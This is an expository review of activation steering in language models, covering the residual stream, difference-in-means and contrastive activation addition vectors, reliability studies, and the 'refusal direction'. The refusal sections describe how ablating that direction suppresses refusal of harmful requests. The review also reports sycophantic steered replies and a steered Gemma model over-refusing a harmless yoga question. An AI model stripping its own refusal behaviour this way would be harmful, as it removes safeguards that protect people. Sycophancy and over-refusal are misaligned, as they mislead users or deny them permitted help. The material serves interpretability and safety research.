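# Steering refusal, sycophancy and style in language models through their internal activations

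## What it means to steer a behaviour from inside a model

Activation steering methods change what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes on the way to each word. The model's trained weights and the user's prompt stay the same. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) gave one of the simplest demonstrations in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on the word "Love", ran it again on "Hate", and subtracted the second set of internal numbers from the first. Then they added the difference to the model's internal numbers while it completed the sentence "I hate you because". This changed the continuation from an insult to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

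Later experiments applied the same arithmetic to three behaviours of chat assistants: refusing requests, deferring to users who are wrong, and writing in a particular style. These experiments all rely on the fact that each layer of the model adds to a running total instead of replacing it.

### The running total

Almost every current language model is a transformer. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and swaps each token for a list of numbers, called its embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers. The list at a given layer and token position is called an activation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, for its experiments. This model has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers.

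A layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network (the MLP), and each part adds its output to what is already there. Leaving out some normalisation steps, and writing $x_i^{(l)}$ for the activation at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

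The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

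The MLP works on one position at a time. Attention heads, which run in parallel within a layer, move information between positions. Each head takes a low-dimensional extract (often 64 or 128 numbers) from the activations at the current and earlier positions, combines the extracts in a weighted sum, and adds the result to the current position. An opinion the user stated early in the prompt can therefore influence the activation from which the model produces its reply only through attention heads.

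Elhage and colleagues also point out that whatever one layer adds to the stream stays there until another layer cancels it. They worked mostly with toy models of one or two layers, but this property follows from the additions in the formula, so it holds for large models too. If a researcher adds a vector at a middle layer, every later layer receives it, much as if an earlier layer had produced it.

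### Directions, and a hypothesis about them

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a line in that space, and an activation's projection is how far it reaches along that line. The linear representation hypothesis holds that features of text, such as sentiment or topic, correspond to directions, and that a larger projection means more of the feature. If so, moving an activation along a feature's direction should strengthen or weaken that feature.

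The linear representation hypothesis remains unproven, and there is considerable evidence against its strong form, that all features are linear. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, such as language models representing the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in two-digit sums along a spiral. The weak form, that some features are linear, has plenty of support but is hard to refute, because finding a nonlinear feature doesn't rule out linear ones. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of different claims.

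Lee and colleagues' remedy is to tie each claim to one model, one location, one feature and one dataset. An experiment on a small model trained on the board game Othello shows how much the choice of feature matters. A linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to activations, distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When researchers used the probe to distinguish "my stone" from "your stone" instead, accuracy rose to 99 per cent.

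A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA 7B on questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes on the model's activations separated true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's own answers. So the information was present but often didn't affect the output. This is the main reason to intervene on a direction instead of only reading from it.

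### Finding a vector, adding it, removing it

Most of the work on refusal, sycophancy and style finds its direction by averaging. The researcher collects texts that show or call for the behaviour and texts that do not, records an activation for each, and subtracts one average from the other. This is the difference in means:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j^{\text{with}} \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} a_k^{\text{without}}$$

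The texts often come in contrastive pairs that match in everything except the behaviour, so that topic and wording cancel when one text's activations are subtracted from the other's. With pairs, averaging the differences gives the same vector as subtracting the averages.

There are two standard things to do with $r$. Activation addition puts it into the stream, scaled by a steering coefficient $c$. Directional ablation deletes whatever part of the activation lies along it, where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ shrunk to length 1:

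$$\text{addition: } x' = x + c\,r \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } x' = x - (\hat{r}\cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

Here is an invented illustration in two dimensions. Suppose two contrastive pairs give these activations:

| | With the behaviour | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (5, 4) | (1, 1) | (4, 3) |
| Pair 2 | (2, 7) | (0, 2) | (2, 5) |
| Average | (3.5, 5.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | (3, 4) |

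The steering vector $r = (3, 4)$ has length 5, so the unit vector in its direction is $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$. A new activation, $x = (2, 1)$, has a projection of $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$ on that direction.

Adding $r$ with a coefficient of 0.5 gives $(3.5, 3)$ and raises the projection from 2 to 4.5. Ablation removes those 4.5 units, giving $(3.5, 3) - 4.5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$, whose projection is zero. Ablating the original $(2, 1)$ gives the same point, because ablation removes the whole component whatever its size. Subtracting $r$ from the original $x$, with a coefficient of −1, gives $(-1, -3)$, and the projection overshoots zero to −3.

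Addition and ablation also differ in what they test. Adding a vector tests whether it is enough to cause a behaviour, while ablating a direction tests whether the model relies on it for that behaviour. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran both tests in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They added their vector at one layer but ablated the direction at every layer and position, which stops later layers from writing it back into the residual stream.

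### What every experiment has to choose

The first decision is which layer to steer. Turner and colleagues built a vector for the topic of weddings and tried it at each layer of GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model. It worked even at the first layer and best around layer 6, where more than 90 per cent of completions mentioned weddings, against about 2 per cent without steering. The effect faded in later layers. Across the wider literature, Lee and colleagues find the strongest effects in the middle layers. Nobody has a settled explanation for this, and it is a slight problem for the theory, because the mathematical arguments for linear directions apply to the last layer.

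A steering vector can be added at different positions: every token of the prompt, only the prompt's last token, every token of the reply, or every token of both. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares these four options. For a Llama model, the largest coefficient it used was 3 when steering every token, 5 when steering all prompt tokens, and 80 when steering only the last prompt token or only the reply.

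Coefficients from different papers are also hard to compare because they come in different units. Turner and colleagues multiply the raw difference vector by the coefficient. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) set the coefficient relative to the average length of an activation, and note that the added vector often has to be at least as long as the activation itself. Li and colleagues use standard deviations along the direction. A coefficient of 2 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the vector's length and where it is added.

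The last choice is between the whole residual stream and selected attention heads. Li and colleagues took the second course. They fitted a probe to every head in LLaMA 7B, found most of them near chance and the best at 83.3 per cent, and steered only the top-ranked heads:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h\Big(\mathrm{Att}_l^h\big(P_l^h x_l\big) + \alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h\Big)$$

$P$ maps information into the head's small space and $Q$ maps it back out, $\theta$ is the head's direction, $\sigma$ is the spread of activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ is the coefficient. For unselected heads, $\theta$ is zero. This leaves components with no bearing on the behaviour untouched, but it requires searching every head and ranking them by what probes can read, which may not be what the model uses.

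### Why too much steering breaks the text

In the two-dimensional example, a coefficient of 20 would send $(2, 1)$ to $(62, 81)$, about 102 units from the origin, while none of the activations that produced the vector were further out than 7.3. The later layers were never trained on input like that. In real models, steering this strongly typically produces repetitive text. When Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) pushed a model towards sadness in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, its description of a character degenerated into "sadly sadly sadly".

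*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the decline by separating preference from utility. If a model is asked for a restaurant review, for example, preference is how far it leans towards a glowing review over a damning one, and utility is how likely it is to produce a readable review at all. As the coefficient grew, preference rose in a roughly straight line and then flattened out. Utility was highest near a coefficient of zero and fell away on both sides. Past a certain point, increasing the strength adds almost no more of the behaviour and continues to reduce coherence.

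Their explanation is that ordinary activations cluster in a limited region of the space and steering pushes them out of it. Xu and colleagues assume this region exists, and curves derived from that assumption fit the data well, which is suggestive but indirect evidence. Luo and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. They trained a separate model on a billion activations to learn what normal ones look like, then used it to move steered activations back towards normal. The text became more fluent at the same strength of steering effect, as expected if leaving the normal region had caused the damage. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports a consistent benefit from rescaling each steered activation to its original length, which takes much less computation.

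No single coefficient is safe in every case. Konen and colleagues found that the coefficient at which the output broke down varied with the prompt and the target style, and Braun suggests that this kind of variation between prompts may be part of why steering is unreliable.

### Refusal, sycophancy and style

Refusal means declining a request. When Arditi and colleagues prompted a Llama 3 model for a defamatory article about a US president and heroin, its output was that it could not create such content.

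Sycophancy means deferring to the user in ways that make an answer less accurate or candid. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) presented a model with the view that people should eat only dessert at every meal. When they added a sycophancy vector, the model replied, "I think that's a great idea!"

Style is how a text is written, as opposed to its content. When Konen and colleagues asked their model to define happiness, it gave a plain modern definition under one steering vector and described a state "wherein the soul is freed from the bondage of sorrow" under a Shakespearean one.

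Refusal, sycophancy and style are quite different targets for steering. Refusal usually shows in the opening words of a reply. Arditi and colleagues could score it, crudely, by searching replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and they took their vector from positions between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the reply. Steering at that point may determine the whole answer.

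Sycophancy has no such signature, because the same words can be sycophantic or honest. "Yes, you're right" is sycophantic if the user named Sydney as the capital of Australia and honest if the user named Canberra. Whether a reply is sycophantic depends on how it relates to the facts and the user's belief. A set of contrastive texts that only sets agreement against disagreement may therefore yield a vector for agreeing in general. Steering against that vector would make a model contradict users who are right as readily as it would stop the model flattering users who are wrong.

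Style is spread across the whole text, so steering has to last from the first sentence to the last without degrading the grammar. Examples are easy to find, though. Konen and colleagues had 18,395 sentences of Shakespeare with modern translations to average over.

### What a steering result has to show

A convincing result shows that the behaviour moved in the intended direction (effect), that the text stayed fluent and on topic (coherence), and that similar behaviour people want to keep did not move (specificity).

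*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) combines the first two requirements into one score, counting a reply as a success only if the behaviour changed and the reply is coherent. This keeps gibberish from counting as compliance, but a low score doesn't distinguish unchanged behaviour from incoherent replies. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports the effect separately from the damage to fluency, general ability and safety. Researchers check specificity least. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) finds that most earlier studies looked at fluency or benchmark scores at most, and that only a few tested closely related behaviours. A reply can be fluent and still show a lack of specificity. With Arditi and colleagues' refusal vector added, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous, which is an example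 of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

### Beside prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting changes the input, and fine-tuning changes the weights through further training. Steering changes neither, although Xu and colleagues note that adding a fixed vector is mathematically the same as changing a bias term, the constant that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. Fine-tuning can also change the weight matrices, so its effect on an activation depends on what that activation already contains. A prompt's influence also varies across tokens and layers, as *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) observes, whereas a plain steering vector is the same each time it is added. But researchers can set the strength of steering with a number, rather than choosing between words like "positive" and "very positive" in a prompt, and can combine steering with either of the other methods. Steering requires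 direct access to activations, which developers have for their own models and outsiders have mainly for models with public weights.

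## Contrastive activation addition: one method tested on many behaviours

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) builds steering vectors from multiple-choice questions. It produced the vector that led a model to praise an all-dessert diet. Panickssery and colleagues (often cited as Rimsky and colleagues) applied CAA to seven behaviours of Llama 2 Chat: refusal, sycophancy, hallucination, a preference for immediate rewards, a survival instinct, willingness to accept correction, and siding with other AI systems. Because they used the same method throughout, differences in the results can help us understand the behaviours, or at least the questions used to represent them.

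### From a lettered question to a vector

Each training example is a question with two answers, A and B, only one of which shows the behaviour. In one refusal example, the question is how to plagiarise an essay without being caught. Answer A is a tip about rewording sentences, and answer B is a refusal. The researchers ran the model on each question twice, once with the letter A appended and once with B, and recorded the activation at that letter. They averaged the difference between the two activations over 408 questions to get the refusal vector, and over 1,000 questions to get the sycophancy vector.

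The activation of a single letter can carry information about refusal because the model has already processed both answers by then, and its attention heads can bring the content of the chosen answer forward to the letter's position. Panickssery and colleagues checked this by letting the model continue writing after the appended letter. The model usually justified whichever answer it had been given. In one sycophancy question, a Sikh user describes his beliefs and asks which of two statements the model agrees with more. When the sycophantic letter was appended, the model continued, "As a Sikh, I completely agree".

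The sycophancy vector was built from questions like that one. They pair a user's identity or outlook with a matter of opinion, so most have no correct answer. Distinguishing sycophancy from honest agreement requires a different test that uses true and false claims.

The researchers scaled all seven vectors to the same length. To steer a model, they added one vector at a single layer, at every position after the user's prompt. The effect was largest at layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter model and at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

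### Refusal and sycophancy trade places

Panickssery and colleagues scored the results in two ways. In the multiple-choice test, the score is the average probability the model gives to the answer that shows the behaviour, over 50 questions kept out of the training set. In the open-ended test, the model writes a reply and an LLM judge, GPT-4, rates how much of the behaviour it contains, from 0 to 10. For the smaller model, with coefficients of −1, 0 and 1, the scores were:

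| | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, multiple choice (probability) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Refusal, open-ended (0 to 10) | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| Sycophancy, multiple choice (probability) | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Sycophancy, open-ended (0 to 10) | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |

The refusal vector strongly affected which answer the model picked but had no effect on what it wrote. Adding the sycophancy vector made the model slightly less likely to pick the sycophantic answer, yet it more than doubled the sycophancy score of written replies, though from a very low base. The larger model showed the same pattern on multiple choice. Panickssery and colleagues describe CAA as consistently steering all seven behaviours on multiple-choice questions, but their own tables don't support this for sycophancy.

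The refusal comparison isolates the effect of question format better than the sycophancy comparison, because its open-ended questions were multiple-choice questions with the answer options removed. For sycophancy, the researchers wrote new open-ended questions covering a broader range of situations, so the content changed along with the format. The multiple-choice sycophancy questions may also be a poor test. After fine-tuning on the sycophantic answers, the model picked the sycophantic option in only 44 per cent of the held-out questions, compared with at least 84 per cent for each of the other six behaviours when it was fine-tuned towards them.

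An instruction sometimes had a larger effect than the vector. On multiple-choice questions, the larger model's refusal probability started at 0.78. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) to refuse everything raised it to 0.95, while adding the vector raised it to 0.86. The vector was better at reducing refusal. Subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56, compared with 0.74 for an instruction never to refuse, and combining the two lowered it to 0.41.

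*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) repeated the open-ended comparison with newer models, including Llama 3.1. Sycophancy again moved in the intended direction, scoring 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added. Refusal fell from 2.62 to 2.25 when the vector was subtracted, but it also fell, to 2.51, when the vector was added. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether the vector was added or subtracted, which looks more like general disturbance than control. Some replies also never ended, which a multiple-choice test can't detect.

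### Inputs that move the wrong way

Average scores can hide what happens on individual questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, built CAA vectors for 40 datasets, most of them about a model's attitudes or personality, and applied them to Llama 2 7B Chat and the larger Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They measured the model's leaning on each question $x$ by its logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

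$$m(x) = \mathrm{logit}(y^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y^-)$$

Here $y^+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour and $y^-$ is the other one. Tan and colleagues varied the coefficient from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the resulting values of $m$, and used its slope as their measure of steerability. A slope of 2 means that raising the coefficient by 1 multiplies the odds of $y^+$ by about seven. A negative slope means that steering towards the behaviour makes the model less likely to choose $y^+$.

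In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, even where the average slope was positive. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar pattern on 36 datasets with the Llama model. Steering lowered the logit difference, the opposite of the intended effect, on about a third of all questions, and the share in a single dataset ranged from 3 to 50 per cent. These figures include any fall, however small, so the model's actual choice may not have changed. Still, when inputs split evenly, the direction of the effect on any one of them is hardly more predictable than a coin toss.

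Part of the trouble came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had shuffled the letters so that A and B each marked the wanted answer half the time, which should stop a vector from encoding "choose B". Even so, steering worked better when the wanted answer had a particular letter, which was B in a dataset about accepting changes to the model's goals and A in one about a model's awareness of being a language model. Questions answered with Yes or No showed a similar bias. Correcting for a model's ordinary preference for one letter wouldn't fix this, because the bias affects how far steering moves the answer. The format explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained.

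Steering success depended more on the dataset than on the model. Datasets on which steering worked well in Llama tended to work well in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Braun and colleagues also tried seven ways of building the contrastive pairs, using instructions, worked examples, appended answers and combinations of these. The resulting vectors often pointed in very different directions, but none of the seven methods was clearly more reliable than the others. A shortage of examples didn't explain the unreliable steering, since they found that about 150 pairs were enough to give a stable vector for most datasets.

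Tan and colleagues also tested whether a vector still works when the prompt changes. They added instructions encouraging or discouraging the behaviour to the system prompt or the user's message. Vectors that steered well under the original prompt mostly continued to do so, with a rank correlation across datasets of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors transferred less well when the new prompt had already changed the model's behaviour. This is a practical problem, because steering is most useful for producing behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

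### Predicting which vectors will work

Braun and colleagues found two warning signs in the activations used to build each vector. These activations are available before any steering takes place.

One is directional agreement, which is how closely the difference within each pair points the same way as the average difference. Cosine similarity measures this, and is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors pointing opposite ways. In the two-dimensional illustration in the previous section, the pairs differed by (4, 3) and (2, 5), and the average was (3, 4). Each difference has a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with the average, so the average represents both well. If the differences had been (4, 3) and (−4, 3), the average would have been (0, 3), with a cosine similarity of only 0.6 to each. Adding that vector would leave out the first component,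 which is the larger one in both differences.

The other is separation. Draw a line through the average activation with the behaviour and the average without it, and project every activation onto that line. The discriminability index compares the gap between the two groups with their spread:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2\right)}}$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages of the projected groups, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If both standard deviations are 2, $d'$ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily. Datasets with high agreement and clear separation had larger steering effects and fewer questions where steering worked in the wrong direction.

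Braun's explanation is that adding one fixed vector suits only behaviours that the model represents along one consistent direction. For other behaviours, the average is a compromise between several directions. His thesis also reports that other lines through the activations, chosen to separate the groups, did so even in datasets that steered badly. This is weak evidence that a better direction exists, because he fitted those lines to 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, and with so many dimensions some line will separate almost any two groups of that size.

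Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the search to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert r \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_-)}$$

The numerator is the squared length of the steering vector $r$. The denominator adds up how much the activations vary within each group, over all dimensions. A high ratio means that the behaviour changes the activations a lot compared with everything else that varies between questions. $d'$, by contrast, counts only the spread along the steering direction.

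| Predictor | What it measures | Correlation with steerability across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Gap between the groups relative to their total spread | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Mean alignment | Directional agreement, as in Braun and colleagues | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Manifold capacity | How few random dimensions are enough to keep the groups apart | 0.47 to 0.76 |
| Intrinsic dimension | How many independent ways the pair differences vary | 0.16 to 0.39 |

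Across all models and datasets, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability (0.76). The correlation was still 0.74 after Bhattarai and Alhanai removed average differences between datasets, so the ratio also tracks differences in steerability within datasets. The ratio could also help in choosing a layer.

To see why it works, they made artificial activations by mixing a known behaviour direction with random noise features, then computed a vector by difference in means. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how close that vector came to the true direction. It was only weakly related to the number of noise features and unrelated to how much they overlapped. So a low ratio probably means that averaging has missed the true direction. In real models nobody knows the true direction, and the evidence there is only a correlation.

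Tan, Braun, Bhattarai and their co-authors all measured shifts between answer options such as A and B. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge this limit, and cite Panickssery and colleagues for a general link between multiple-choice scores and written replies. But that link does not hold for refusal and sycophancy in Panickssery and colleagues' own tables. A good signal-to-noise ratio is therefore a reason to expect a better multiple-choice score, but whether it predicts what the model will write is an open question.

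### The letter or the meaning

If every training question has the wanted answer under C, a vector built from these questions could encode either the meaning of the answer or "choose C". A test that also puts the wanted answer under C can't distinguish these possibilities. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated them in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* by keeping the vector fixed and reassigning the letters.

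Their main test used NormBank, a dataset of social norms that depend on context. Cooking on a boat, for instance, is "expected" of the chef and "taboo" for the engineer. The model has to label each behaviour as taboo, normal or expected. Take a vector built to move answers from taboo towards expected:

| Letter | Meaning when building the vector | Meaning in the test |
|---|---|---|
| A | taboo | expected |
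| B | normal | taboo |
| C | expected | normal |

If the vector encodes the meaning, steering in the test should raise A (now "expected") relative to B (now "taboo"). If it encodes the letters, steering should still raise C relative to A, even though C now stands for "normal".

Steering shifted answers towards the old letters more than towards the intended meaning under all five possible reassignments. Gao and colleagues averaged the results over four models and the three possible pairs of labels, and subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length. With the original letters, steering raised the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to its opposite by 4.63. With the letters reassigned as in the table, the shift towards the old letters was still 3.00, enough to multiply the odds by about 20, while the shift towards the intended meaning was −0.33.

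Further tests varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3. The effect depended more on the symbol than on its position in the list, and it shrank when the symbols changed. In Mistral 7B, it fell from 4.68 with the original letters to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and 0.32 with numbers. Qwen2.5 7B was an exception across this wider set of conditions, responding more to meaning than to symbols.

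Gao and colleagues then looked for the part of the vector responsible. At the layer they steered, they calculated which small changes to the activation would most alter the model's preference among A, B and C. In each model, between 4 and 16 directions accounted for over 90 per cent of this sensitivity. They split the steering vector into a part within those directions and a part outside them. Each part's share of the vector is easiest to state in squared lengths, because the squared lengths of perpendicular parts add up to the squared length of the whole. For example, the vector (3, 4) has a squared length of 25, of which 9, or 36 per cent, comes from the first coordinate.

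The part of the vector within the letter-sensitive directions had 15.4 per cent of its squared length and kept 96.3 per cent of its letter effect. The remaining part had 84.6 per cent of the squared length but kept 1 per cent of the letter effect, and it did little to steer by meaning either.

The meaning effect was on average larger than the letter effect in the middle layers of the models, but the letter effect was larger from about five-eighths of the way through. Gao and colleagues ran their main tests three-quarters of the way through, whereas Panickssery and colleagues had steered the smaller Llama model less than halfway through.

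On another task, Social Chemistry 101, the model judges actions as bad, ok or good. Averaged over the four models, steering moved answers more towards the intended meaning than towards the old letters under all five reassignments. However, in three of the four models, Gao and colleagues steered at an earlier layer on this task than on NormBank, which may explain some of the difference between the two tasks' results. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, steering moved answers more towards the old letters on average, but in Qwen it again moved them more towards the intended meaning under every reassignment.

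Gao and colleagues partly remedied this by averaging vectors built under all six assignments of letters to labels, so that the letters largely cancelled. On NormBank, this reduced the advantage of letters over meaning in all four models. Meaning came to outweigh letters in Llama and Gemma, while letters kept a small advantage in Mistral. Shuffling the letters, as Tan and colleagues did, serves the same purpose, but their results show that a vector balanced this way can still work better on one letter than on another.

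### The published vectors on written answers

The NormBank vectors came from questions with one fixed set of letters, which made the letter effect more likely to appear. Gao and colleagues also tested the vectors published by Panickssery and colleagues. When they swapped A and B, the refusal and hallucination vectors kept between 94 and 110 per cent of their effect on the intended answer, so the letters did not account for those effects. The sycophancy vector had no reliable multiple-choice effect, so the swap could not test whether it depended on the letters.

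They then had the two Llama 2 models write 918 answers to the original open-ended questions, with coefficients of −2, 0 and 2. Three LLM judges (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) rated each answer from 0 to 10, and the median rating was its score. The table shows the changes from steering, with 95 per cent intervals for the written answers. The multiple-choice column shows changes in log-likelihood at a coefficient of 1, so the two columns are comparable in direction but not in size.

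| Behaviour | Model | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 (−0.96 to 0.04) |
| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | +1.74 (1.00 to 2.55) |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 (−0.04 to 1.13) |
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 (−0.65 to 1.24) |
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 (1.66 to 3.82) |

Averaged over the two models, the change in written answers was −0.13 for refusal, +1.11 for sycophancy and +1.60 for hallucination. The judges' scores seem trustworthy, since they had a correlation of 0.93 with the final human scores on 180 of the answers. Two people scored those answers without knowing which were steered, and an author, who also didn't know, settled the larger disagreements. Each judge separately found an increase in sycophancy and hallucination but none in refusal.

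The two models differed in ways the averages don't show. The rise in sycophancy is clear only in the smaller model and the rise in hallucination only in the larger one, although the multiple-choice scores for hallucination were high in both. So even for a behaviour that appears to pass both tests, a large multiple-choice effect was a poor guide to what a particular model would write.

The refusal result is the most secure, since the original experiment, this rerun and *How Far Can You Steer?* all found that adding the CAA vector did not increase refusal in written replies. The letter swap makes it unlikely that the vector encodes only a letter. The vector appears to encode something about refusing answers, but it changes the model's choice between two supplied answers, and declining a request in the model's own words may depend on something else. Steering with a different vector can induce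 refusal. The vector that stopped a Gemma model from listing the benefits of yoga came from harmful and harmless requests, without lettered answers.

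## The refusal direction, and whether refusal has only one

Unlike the CAA refusal vector, the vector that Arditi and colleagues built from harmful and harmless requests changes what models write. Their paper's title says that a single direction mediates refusal. Later researchers have found other directions that have the same effect, a separate direction for harmfulness, and different directions for different reasons to refuse. Most of these findings are compatible with the original experiments but not with the idea that refusal has only one direction.

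### A vector from harmful and harmless requests

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful requests, such as one for a guide to cheating in online exams, and 128 harmless ones, such as one for two benefits of going to college. A chat model receives a request inside a template, which adds a few tokens to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. They recorded activations at these template tokens in every layer, and computed the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests for each combination of token and layer.

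This gave dozens or hundreds of candidate vectors for each model. To choose one, they tested the candidates on 32 more requests of each kind, looking for a vector that induced refusal when added and suppressed it when removed, with little other effect on the model's output. In nine of the 13 models, the chosen vector came from the last token before the reply.

The models came from five families and ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their developers had used different kinds of safety training, so the finding isn't limited to one company's method.

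While choosing vectors, Arditi and colleagues estimated refusal from the first token of the reply. Refusals usually open with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", so the total probability $P$ of the tokens that begin these phrases is a quick substitute for reading whole replies. They converted it to log-odds, which are zero when a refusal is as likely as not:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

They had kept only harmless requests whose log-odds were zero or below without steering. The table shows the average log-odds with the vector added. The last column converts that average into a probability, so it indicates the probability for a typical request.

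| Model family and sizes | Average log-odds of a refusal | Equivalent probability (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B, 7B, 14B, 72B | 1.6, 1.1, 1.6, 1.9 | 84, 75, 83, 87 |
| Yi 6B, 34B | 2.0, 1.9 | 88, 87 |
| Gemma 2B, 7B | 6.7, 6.9 | 99.9, 99.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, 13B, 70B | 5.9, 2.8, 5.2 | 99.7, 94, 99.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, 70B | 7.7, 0.1 | over 99.9, 53 |

The researchers rejected any candidate that scored zero or less, so every selected candidate was bound to have a positive score, though not necessarily a large one. The largest Llama 3 model barely passed. A reply can also begin with "I" without being a refusal. A separate test avoided both problems by using 100 new harmless requests and searching complete replies for refusal phrases. Adding the vector made models refuse these requests, which they normally answered.

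Removing the direction from a model's activations suppresses refusal of harmful requests, which shows that the model relies on the direction when it refuses. Adding the direction is also enough to cause refusal.

Choosing vectors by looking for stock phrases in the model's output might have favoured a direction for the words "I cannot" over one for refusal. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) chose directions and layers by comparing activations, without looking at any output, and their vectors steered about as well as those from earlier methods. Finding a direction that controls refusal therefore doesn't seem to depend on searching for particular phrases.

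Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and acknowledge that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger". They picked the best candidate for each model and had no reason to look for others that worked independently of it, so a direction that passes both tests may not be the only one.

### A cone of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other directions by training vectors instead of averaging activations. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding more of it made refusal more likely and removing it suppressed refusal without changing replies to harmless requests. They did this for models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

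The trained vectors induced refusal on 128 harmless requests more effectively than difference in means did. Removing the difference-in-means direction also lowers a model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The loss was about 40 per cent smaller when the trained directions were removed instead, which suggests that the difference-in-means direction captures something besides refusal.

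Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They call such a region a concept cone. A cone with $N$ dimensions contains every mixture of $N$ basis vectors $b_i$, provided that none of the weights $\lambda_i$ is negative and they are not all zero:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

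The basis vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular. If they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane in which neither coordinate is negative. The direction (0.6, 0.8) is inside it and (−1, 0) is not. The weights can't be negative because subtracting a basis vector would work against refusal.

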